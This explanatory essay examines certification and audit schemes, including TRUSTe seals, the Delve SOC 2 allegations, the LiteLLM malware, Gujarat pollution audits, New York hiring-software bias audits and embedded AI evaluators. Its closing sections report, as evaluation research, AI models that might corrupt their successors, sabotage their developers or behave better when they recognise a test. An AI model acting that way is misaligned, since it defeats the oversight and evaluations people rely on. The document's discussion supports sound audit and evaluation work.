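TRUSTe's seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org. Complicated sites have more ways to fail an automated test than simple ones, so Edelman also looked only at sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. Among these, the difference was smaller but still statistically significant.

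A more serious objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. TRUSTe's privacy seal didn't limit how many emails a member sent or what software it offered. One member, Maxmoolah, promised free gifts, and a tester who gave it an email address got 485 messages a week. Its privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, so it may not have broken TRUSTe's rules. Edelman argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct and that SiteAdvisor's tests were closer to what they cared about. He seems right about what the seal was worth to visitors, but this doesn't show that TRUSTe failed to apply its own rules. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as the paper discloses, and SiteAdvisor stood to benefit if people lost faith in seals.

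Edelman's results don't show that TRUSTe accepted everyone, because it could have rejected most of the untrustworthy applicants and still ended up with members who were worse than average. Suppose it had turned away one applicant in ten, all of them untrustworthy, and that 5.4% of the rest were untrustworthy too. About 15% of all applicants would then have been untrustworthy, six times the rate among sites without a seal, and TRUSTe would have rejected about two-thirds of them.

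Members also seem to have got worse over time. Edelman checked old membership lists against SiteAdvisor's later tests and found that none of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. This assumes that the sites had not changed between being listed and being tested. If that is roughly right, the early members gave the seal a good reputation that later ones could exploit.

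An issuer can keep selling a seal like this as long as some visitors are slow to learn to ignore it or never do. In theory, people should all learn this eventually, and companies should stop paying for the seal. Sites could test whether it affected visitors by showing it to some and not others, and hundreds of sites renewed every year, at a price of up to $7,999.

### What Delve sold

Delve, a start-up that Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded in 2023 after dropping out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, promised to get customers ready for SOC 2 and similar certifications in days instead of months. It said AI agents would collect the evidence, write reports and watch for gaps. Investors valued it at $300 million in July 2025, and Kocalar told Inc. magazine that it had more than 1,000 customers by January 2026, according to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*. The Tech reports in *Delve,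 AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) that some of these customers handle Americans' health data.

In late December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed a few hundred customers to say that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their audit reports had been open to the public. The sender also alleged that the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik confirmed the leak, which he blamed on human error, but told customers that their reports were valid.

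On 18 March 2026, someone using the name DeepDelver published a long article based on the leaked files. DeepDelver claimed to work for a former customer and to have exchanged information with people at other customers. Some readers wondered whether a competitor was behind the article.

### The allegations and Delve's answer

In a normal SOC 2 report, the company describes its systems and lists its controls, while the independent accountant decides how to test them and writes the conclusions. DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that Delve was also writing the accountant's part, and that the accountants were signing it without proper checks. DeepDelver also accused Delve of supplying invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place.

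The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports. According to DeepDelver, 493 of them shared the same oddly worded sentence about security software. All 259 Type II reports had the same tests and conclusions, including one with a word missing ("because there no security incidents reported"). Some drafts contained the accountant's verdict before the customer had filled in a description of the company.

Some of the shared conclusions are unlikely to be true of every customer. For example, all 259 Type II reports recorded no significant changes to people, roles or responsibilities during the period. Even if each company had a 99% chance of making no such change, there would be only about a 7% chance that none of the 259 made one. Start-ups hire and reorganise often, so the real chance would be far smaller.

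Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied that the company issued reports. Delve said it collected information, gave auditors access to the evidence and provided a draft, and that licensed auditors, whom customers could choose, then tested the controls independently and issued the final reports. Delve also argued that reports naturally resemble each other when many customers adopt the same controls, and that the board minutes and other documents were templates for customers to edit.

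Both sides agree that Delve supplied templates and drafts, so their main dispute is over what the auditors did next. Shared controls would explain why so many reports have the same wording and even the same tests, but not why they have identical results. Kaushik had described the leaked files as drafts, and the final reports could have been sound if the auditors replaced the ready-made conclusions with their own after testing. DeepDelver alleged that the auditors signed the drafts more or less unchanged. Comparing the signed reports with the auditors' test records would show who was right.

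Delve's position changed somewhat in the following weeks. Kaushik acknowledged in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering customers free new audits and stopping any automation that touched audits. It also promised customers direct contact with their auditors. It had already promised to label its templates more clearly as guidance. None of this amounts to an admission of fraud, but removing audit firms suggests that Delve was not sure of all its auditors.

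Kaushik also alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences to steal the company's data. In a video on 3 April, the founders called the articles a "coordinated smear campaign". The motive may have been to smear Delve, but stolen documents can still be genuine. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Kocalar described this as "parting ways".

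### What customers and their buyers did

Several customers acted before anyone had established the facts. The voice-dictation company Wispr Flow did an internal audit, reported gaps "between policy and implementation" and hired one of Delve's rivals. 11x, which makes AI sales agents, said it would change providers, and Bland, which makes AI agents for phone calls, hired an independent auditor. Lovable, a popular programming service that Delve had advertised as a customer, said it had already left in late 2025. Sherry reports that Delve removed all references to clients from its website.

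Wispr Flow's gaps are the closest thing here to independent evidence that a customer's paperwork didn't match its practice. They don't show whether Delve, the auditor or Wispr Flow itself was at fault. Conversely, a customer may have had good security all along. Scape said in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls existed and worked independently of Delve. If DeepDelver is right, a report would not help a buyer tell Scape from a company with no controls.

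DeepDelver's account of their own employer is perhaps the most useful part for buyers, because it embarrasses the author. The company had no time to rewrite its security policies, so it adopted some that it knew were false. Delve first quoted the company $15,000, then accepted $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a penetration test at that price. A web page listing the company's security measures was ready to publish before the company had done any of the work.

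Many large buyers never looked at the resulting report, according to DeepDelver. Others sent questionnaires, which the company answered with claims it knew were false. It got into trouble only when buyers asked to see the documents behind the claims, such as the results of the simulated attack, which had never taken place. It lost several sales as a result. So a buyer who couldn't examine the vendor's systems could still have learned a lot by asking for one underlying document. The clinic could do the same, though it might need help to tell a real test report from a template.

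### The accountants' response

The AICPA acted on audit firms rather than on companies like Delve. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), published in the institute's own Journal of Accountancy, warns that some accountants rely too heavily on outside platforms and produce SOC 2 reports with identical tests and risk assessments. It does not name any firm, but it says such work does not meet professional standards.

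AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) explains that firms in its programme must have another accountant review their work every three years. A reviewer who reads only one copied report might find nothing wrong, because the copying is visible only when the report is compared with another. Under new guidance from May 2026, reviewers who see warning signs, such as an unreasonably short timetable, should therefore compare several SOC 2 reports, often about five. Firms that fail the review may have to change their procedures or have an outsider check their finished work.

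This would be a good test for the kind of copying that DeepDelver alleged, since comparing two reports could be enough to reveal it. But it may come late, because a firm that signed 200 reports a year could issue 600 between reviews, and buyers would already have relied on most of them. The guidance also applies to how accountants did their work, so it can't establish whether a software company misled its customers.

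### Malware in LiteLLM

Less than a week after DeepDelver's article, the company behind LiteLLM had a serious security failure. LiteLLM is a free software library that many AI products use to send requests to models from different developers. The company had obtained SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications through Delve.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public site for Python software. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware that spreads through Kubernetes* (2026) reports that the added code stole passwords and access keys, spread to other machines and left a hidden way back in. Neither version matched anything in LiteLLM's official code repository. The attackers apparently used a compromised security scanner, which the project ran when building its software, to steal the credentials for publishing new versions.

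Callum McMahon of FutureSearch discovered the LiteLLM malware because a mistake in its second version made it keep launching copies of itself until McMahon's computer crashed. In *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*, Willison (2026) linked to McMahon's record of using Claude to confirm the problem and decide whom to tell.

According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026), McMahon's company found the malware 56 minutes after the second version appeared. The attackers then spammed the public discussion of the malware and used stolen accounts to close it. PyPI blocked all downloads of LiteLLM at 13:38 UTC, two hours and 46 minutes after that version appeared. If the malware had not crashed anything, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

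Both of LiteLLM's certifications cover this kind of weakness in general terms. SOC 2 has criteria on who can change software and on risks from suppliers, and ISO 27001 includes controls for secure development and the supply chain. Whether an examiner checked the PyPI publishing credentials would depend on the scope and the controls LiteLLM had listed. For instance, a SOC 2 report on a company's paid online service could leave out its free library.

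Even a careful examination might not have prevented the attack. An auditor can check that a company limits access to its publishing credentials and reviews the tools it uses, but LiteLLM's scanner was a security tool that a reviewer might well have approved. The attack shows that buyers can infer little about a company's future security from a SOC 2 certification, but it doesn't show that Delve's process was faulty.

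The clinic would have been in an even weaker position, because it would have seen the vendor's certificate but probably never have heard of LiteLLM. If the vendor used LiteLLM to reach the model, the malware could have exposed the passwords protecting patients' recordings.

### Inspection, withdrawal and certifiers with something to lose

Edelman compared TRUSTe with a stricter rival, BBBOnLine. Applicants for BBBOnLine's privacy seal had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen rules. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. Only 3 (1%) of the 287 sites with BBBOnLine's seal were untrustworthy.

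With so few sites, that could be luck. If BBBOnLine's members had been no better than other sites, there would still have been about a 7% chance of finding three or fewer bad ones. When Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or forms, the estimate for BBBOnLine turned negative, though that could also be chance. The comparison suggests that stricter checks avoid the worst adverse selection, but it doesn't prove that they produce a seal worth having.

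Strictness also limited the seal's reach. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications and issued only 631 privacy certificates before it closed the programme to new applicants. Its easier "reliability" seal had about 50,000 members, who were somewhat less trustworthy. Similarly, a thorough certificate that few AI vendors hold doesn't help buyers much in choosing between the rest.

Surprise inspections are one way to get more out of a limited number of checks. A vendor usually knows which months a Type II report will cover. If the report covers three months, and the vendor follows its controls then but neglects them for the rest of the year, the report can be spotless. An inspector who arrived in a random month would have a 75% chance of catching it. There is good evidence from workplace safety that random inspections change behaviour. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied workplaces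 that California's safety regulator had chosen at random, and found that injury rates fell by 9.4% compared with similar workplaces it had not chosen. Those inspectors could impose fines, which a private certifier normally can't.

A certifier can withdraw a certificate, but it loses a paying customer when it does. TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2004 it cleared Gratis Internet after users complained. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, even though its privacy policy said it would not.

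As with sellers, reputation gives a certifier a financial reason to be strict only if it expects to lose more from being exposed than it earns by accepting bad members. TRUSTe charged members up to about $8,000 a year and earned nothing from applicants it turned away. If a bad member paying the top fee had a 1% chance of being exposed each year, rejecting it would have made financial sense only if exposure would lose TRUSTe more than $800,000. TRUSTe does not seem to have lost anything near that much over Gratis. It also matters who chooses and pays the examiner. In an experiment in India, changing this made auditors' reports more accurate.

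A certifier can go out of business when powerful companies that depend on it stop trusting it. DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued the digital certificates that let a web browser confirm it has reached the real website. In 2011 hackers used its systems to create false certificates, including one for Google. The main browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt within weeks. Ordinary users didn't have to know about DigiNotar, because a few browser makers made the decision for them. A few very large buyers of AI products, or the cloud companies that resell them, could do something similar by refusing reports from audit firms they found careless.

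Edelman also suggests making certifiers liable for negligence and publishing complaints about the companies they certify. TRUSTe's terms, by contrast, prohibited users from relying on its certifications. A certifier that had to pay for its mistakes would probably check more and charge more, and some applicants would give up. Higher fees would hurt honest start-ups with little money, but stricter checks would keep out companies that could pass only lax ones.

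## Audits paid for by the company being audited

An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the client. Suppose the clinic's vendor pays a firm $50,000 a year to audit how it handles recordings. The vendor chooses the firm, agrees with it on what to examine, and can replace it the next year. The clinic relies on the report but has no say in who writes it, and may never learn that an earlier auditor reached a worse conclusion.

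An auditor who signs a false report also risks losing other clients if someone exposes it. Suppose the auditor has *n* equally valuable clients, would lose one by reporting honestly, and would lose all of them if exposed. Honesty is then more profitable only if the chance of exposure is greater than 1/*n*. That is about 7% for a firm with 15 clients and 0.1% for one with 1,000, so a large firm has more reason to report honestly. But some clients may prefer a lenient auditor, in which case a reputation for leniency brings in business.

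### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Outsiders can seldom tell whether an auditor was too lenient, because they don't know what an honest auditor would have found. Pollution audits are easier to check, because a second team can measure the same chimney or drain. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that used such second measurements, run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

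From 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting plants had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

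The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around two cities. A random draw left 240 of them on the old terms and put 233 on new terms, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
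- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants still audited on the old terms, without having warned the auditors that they might. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit and put 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% of the plants over the limit and only 19% in that band. If plants had been aiming to stay just under the limit, the colleges' readings would have clustered in that band too.

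The table combines eight air and water pollutants.

| | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new terms therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time and reported more violations at the plants on the new terms, so the result doesn't seem to be explained by better auditors choosing to work on those terms.

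The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants on the new terms than at those on the old terms (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants on the old terms account for part of this difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine.

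Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. So more honest audits seem to have changed behaviour only where a bad result was likely to have serious consequences.

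The experiment made all four changes at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. The experiment also ended after two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

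### Which changes AI could copy

Assigning auditors and paying them from a fund do not depend on measuring pollution, so the same approach could be used for AI. A city, an insurer or a group of large buyers could keep a list of qualified AI auditors, assign them at random and pay them from a fund to which every vendor contributes. Someone would need the power to make vendors accept their assigned auditor. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, whereas a group of buyers could only refuse to buy.

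The repeat measurements and accuracy bonuses work only if a second auditor can measure the same thing as the first. A few facts about AI tools can be checked this way. For example, if one auditor reported errors in 1% of the clinic's notes, a second could compare another 500 drafts with their recordings and expect to find errors in about five. If 25 had errors, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance, provided the tool had not changed between the audits.

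But many AI audits assess whether a company's precautions are adequate, which no instrument measures. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that New York City's rules for auditing hiring software largely let the auditor decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could easily disagree, so a bonus for matching the second auditor would reward auditors for agreeing, whether or not they were right.

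One way to test auditors who are paid by the company they audit is to plant faults that they should find. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires an inspector changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could give auditors a copy of an AI hiring tool altered to score women lower, or company records that include a few forgeries. An auditor who missed these would probably miss real faults too, although one who found them might still overlook other kinds of faults.

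### What a New York bias audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. It applies to employers whose software uses machine learning or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The employer must have the software audited every year, publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software. The vendor that built the software has no such duties.

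The main statistic is the impact ratio. For each group of applicants, this is

(share of the group selected) / (share selected in the group with the highest rate).

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the software advances 50 of the men and 42 of the women. The impact ratio for women is 0.42/0.50 = 0.84. Auditors must calculate this ratio by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but they don't have to calculate it by age or disability. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to reach 0.8 or to stop using software that falls short.

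With only 100 men and 100 women, a ratio of 0.84 is weak evidence, because the underlying ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.1. Missing data can also change the result. If another 20 women had not stated their sex and the software had advanced only four of them, it would have advanced 46 of 120 women in total, and the ratio would fall to 0.77. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all the audits they could find and concluded that many of the tools could violate the four-fifths rule once missing data were taken into account.

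For software that gives scores instead of selecting people, the audit compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This comparison may not reflect how an employer uses the scores. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women scored above the median, the two rates would be equal, giving a ratio of 1. But if the employer interviewed only the ten highest scorers, and eight of them were men, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's would be 0.25.

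The auditor must be a third party with no financial stake in the software or the employer. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year can still qualify as independent. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, who disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Auditors also had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. An employer that rents its software usually can't see the model or its training data, so it can't show them to an auditor.

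The arithmetic is easy to automate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software their auditing firm built to do it. The problems they found while building it included how reliable the data is and which demographic groups the audits cover.

### Missing audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

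The others did not necessarily break the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The employer decides whether any of these conditions applies. Two employers could use the same product and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers who replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

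The published audits looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But people in the audit industry estimated in interviews that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. The employer did not answer the researchers' questions and may simply have stopped using the software.

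Selective publication could make the public record very misleading, even if every auditor is honest. If 40 of 100 audits had poor results, and employers published all 60 good ones but only two of the poor ones, about 3% of the published audits would show poor results. Employers have a reason to withhold poor results, because a low ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination. Breaking Local Law 144 costs at most $1,500 per violation per day, but a lawsuit could cost far more.

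Gujarat had a similar problem under both the old and new terms. About 30% of plants in each group failed to submit an audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants were more likely to skip it. Changing who pays the auditor doesn't help much if companies with something to hide can avoid the audit.

### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. In public testimony, DCWP said it had received few complaints and described its approach as "education-first". But rejected applicants can rarely tell whether the law covers the software that assessed them, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply.

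In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached DCWP. If real callers fared no better, most of their complaints never reached it either.

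DCWP also examined audits published by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, though some might turn out not to be violations. DLA Piper reports that DCWP did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential problems included issues with the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells these audits, so it could benefit from stricter enforcement.

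DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It has promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, consult technical experts, and check that employers renew their audits each year. It may also interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their software. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

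These promises are the main change since the review. They should make it easier to catch a poor audit that an employer has published, but they do much less about employers that publish nothing. Employers also still choose their own auditors and decide whether the law applies to them.

### When a narrow audit sounds broad

Gerchick and colleagues found that employers and vendors had described these audits as fuller evaluations of bias than they are. An employer could comply by publishing a ratio of 0.5, yet early news coverage told readers that companies would have to prove their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias.

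A vendor that advertises its software as "independently audited for bias" could mislead employers, who might assume that the auditor looked at age and disability or examined their own applicants. The rules allow an audit to pool data from several employers that use the same software, so a good average could hide poor results at one of them. The vendor can reasonably defend the wording, because the law itself calls the exercise a bias audit and the city chose the statistics. A vendor that commissions an audit voluntarily also discloses more than a competitor that does nothing.

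Outside New York, the word "audited" is even less informative, because often no law defines what the auditor must measure. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of people and organisations working on algorithm audits, warns that it is hard to verify claims that an AI product has been audited. A buyer can learn more by asking for the full report and checking which version of the product the auditor tested, on whose data and for which faults. The buyer can also ask whether the vendor commissioned other audits that it did not publish.

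### The case for letting companies pay

The company being audited often pays for the audit, for good reasons. If 500 clinics each commissioned a $50,000 audit of the same vendor, they would spend $25 million on work that one auditor could do once. They could split the cost of one audit at $100 each, but every clinic would be tempted to let the others pay. The vendor can avoid this problem by paying for the audit and including the cost in its price. The vendor also holds the records and may be more willing to open them to a firm it has chosen.

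Company accounts are the most familiar example. A company normally pays the accountants who check its books, yet investors find the results useful enough to rely on. But there have been serious failures. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, approved misleading accounts at the energy company Enron and collapsed in 2002. The risk of losing its thousands of other clients should have made Andersen careful, but the partners who handled Enron had a lot to gain from keeping that one client happy.

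The United States responded that year with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created a body that decides who may audit public companies and can investigate and fine auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. The Act restricted which other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit, but those companies still pay for their audits.

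Duflo and colleagues think large auditing firms with reputations to protect have better incentives than Gujarat's small ones, but that recent US history suggests these incentives are not enough without a regulator. They also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

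Lessons from financial audits may not apply to AI. Accountants work to detailed standards, and a company that overstates its cash will eventually run out of money, which leads people to ask what the auditor missed. A hiring tool could unfairly reject older applicants for years without any similar event to prompt questions. A lenient AI auditor is therefore less likely to be found out, so the auditor's reputation gives buyers less protection.

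### Making auditors less dependent

There are several ways to weaken the auditor's reasons for being lenient, each with its own requirements.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a third party | The company can't shop for a lenient auditor | Power to make the company accept the auditor |
| Payment from a pool | The auditor's fee doesn't depend on pleasing the company | A fee high enough to cover the work |
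| Repeat checks | False reports are more likely to come to light | A fact that a second auditor can measure |
| Auditor liability | The auditor bears some of the cost of a bad report | Someone able to prove that the report caused a loss |
| Public register | Readers can compare auditors and notice missing reports | A list of who should have filed one |

Gujarat provides good evidence for the first three together, and Duflo and colleagues explain why they might not work separately. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a secret payment from the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some repeat checks. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of sampling might still invent the numbers.

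Checks don't have to be frequent if the auditor can't predict them. If each plant had a 20% chance of a repeat check, an auditor who falsified results at ten plants would have an 89% chance of at least one being checked. The same rate would work for AI audits that produce a number, such as an impact ratio or an error rate. Repeat checks would be less useful for judgements about a company's precautions, unless the checker planted faults for the auditor to find.

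Holding auditors liable doesn't require a second auditor, but it depends on what a court can establish, and a rejected job applicant would struggle to prove any loss. Heavy liability could also drive away careful auditors, since even they sometimes miss things. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, if they follow established best practices.

A public register is probably the cheapest remedy and the easiest to add to an existing law. Wright and colleagues recommend one for New York, where employers post audits on their own websites in whatever format they like. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits. They found that employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same address as the old one, erasing the earlier results. With a register, anyone could see whether an employer's ratios had improved or whether it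 had changed auditors after a bad year. They could also spot copied text like that alleged by DeepDelver in Delve's reports.

Comparing auditors' records could also help identify lenient ones. If 80% of tools normally passed, an honest auditor would have only about a 1% chance of passing 20 out of 20. An auditor with that record might have unusually good clients, but this would be much less likely if auditors were assigned at random. A register would do little about employers that decide the law doesn't apply to them, unless every employer using hiring software had to file an entry.

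Brundage and colleagues want auditors of the most advanced AI developers to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They call for standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees US accountants, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, so their employers could gain business from the proposal but would also have to answer to the new body.

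## Outside evaluators inside leading AI companies

Three of the organisations whose staff helped write that proposal, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, agreed in 2026 to work inside leading AI companies. Evaluators working there can examine things the clinic will never see, such as training records and models that aren't yet on sale. The clinic gets only the published report, so it depends on what the company lets evaluators examine and publish.

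### What an evaluator needs

OpenAI has supported outside tests of its models before release since GPT-4 in 2023. But external evaluators often tested only the final version, shortly before it went on sale, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo Research, which studies whether models work against their developers, gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A developer may use a model internally long before selling it, and a misbehaving model could do serious damage inside the company, for example by corrupting its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's precautions, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging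 Face hack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

Brundage and colleagues describe the access that evaluators need. Evaluators should be able to test several versions of a model, including some without safety filters, to see the worst that could happen if the filters failed. They also need internal records, such as logs of computing use, which could reveal a large training run that nobody had mentioned. Interviews with staff can provide information that was never written down. Evaluators also need time to follow up on surprises and the right to publish conclusions that the company dislikes.

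Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise in how tests can go wrong and should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

Developers have a legitimate security concern, because an evaluator that holds valuable secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues suggest having evaluators work on the developer's premises or on devices the developer monitors.

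### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit can be right about everything it covers and still give the wrong impression of a company. An auditor might examine the main product and miss a version with weaker filters that the company built for one customer, or approve settings that the company changes a week later. An auditor might also find good security around the public service without checking whether thieves could copy the model's weights from the machines used for training.

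Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how far an audit has ruled out mistakes like these. The costs below are loose estimates.

| Level | What evaluators examine | What they take on trust | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | One system, through black-box access to several versions, plus some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company tells them, including how it trained the model | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 |
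| AAL-2 (moderate) | One or more systems, with partial access to their inner workings, samples of logs, decision records, and interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Months; $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Every model, including its weights, and major decisions as the company makes them | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Years; several million dollars a year |
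| AAL-4 (very high) | All of this, plus the chips themselves and unannounced inspections, by several separate teams | That nobody has invented a way to cheat that the designers of the checks did not foresee | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

A typical AAL-1 conclusion would be that evaluators found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They would probably notice an obvious gap between the company's policies and its other documents, but not one between those documents and what staff do.

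At AAL-2, evaluators rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests, which can expose cherry-picked results. They also run statistical comparisons, like those researchers use to catch dishonest hosts, to check that the model on sale is the one they examined. A company could still hide something where the evaluators didn't look.

AAL-3 auditors may look at anything, and someone other than the audited company has to pay them. AAL-4 auditors assume that the company may be cheating with great skill and plenty of money. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

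In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. To rule out a hidden training run, auditors need a complete account of what the company's chips have done, which is technically hard to produce. AAL-4 also requires records that nobody can secretly alter and chips that generate proof of what they ran. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tested a secure setup that protects both the evaluator's tests and the developer's model, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. If companies and governments invested heavily and soon, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 later that year.

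They rated the best practice of the time as AAL-1 and recommended AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The following month, Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit, had started work.

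*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six evaluators from METR can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team. Anthropic supplies their computers and office space. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions of sensitive information. Its other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

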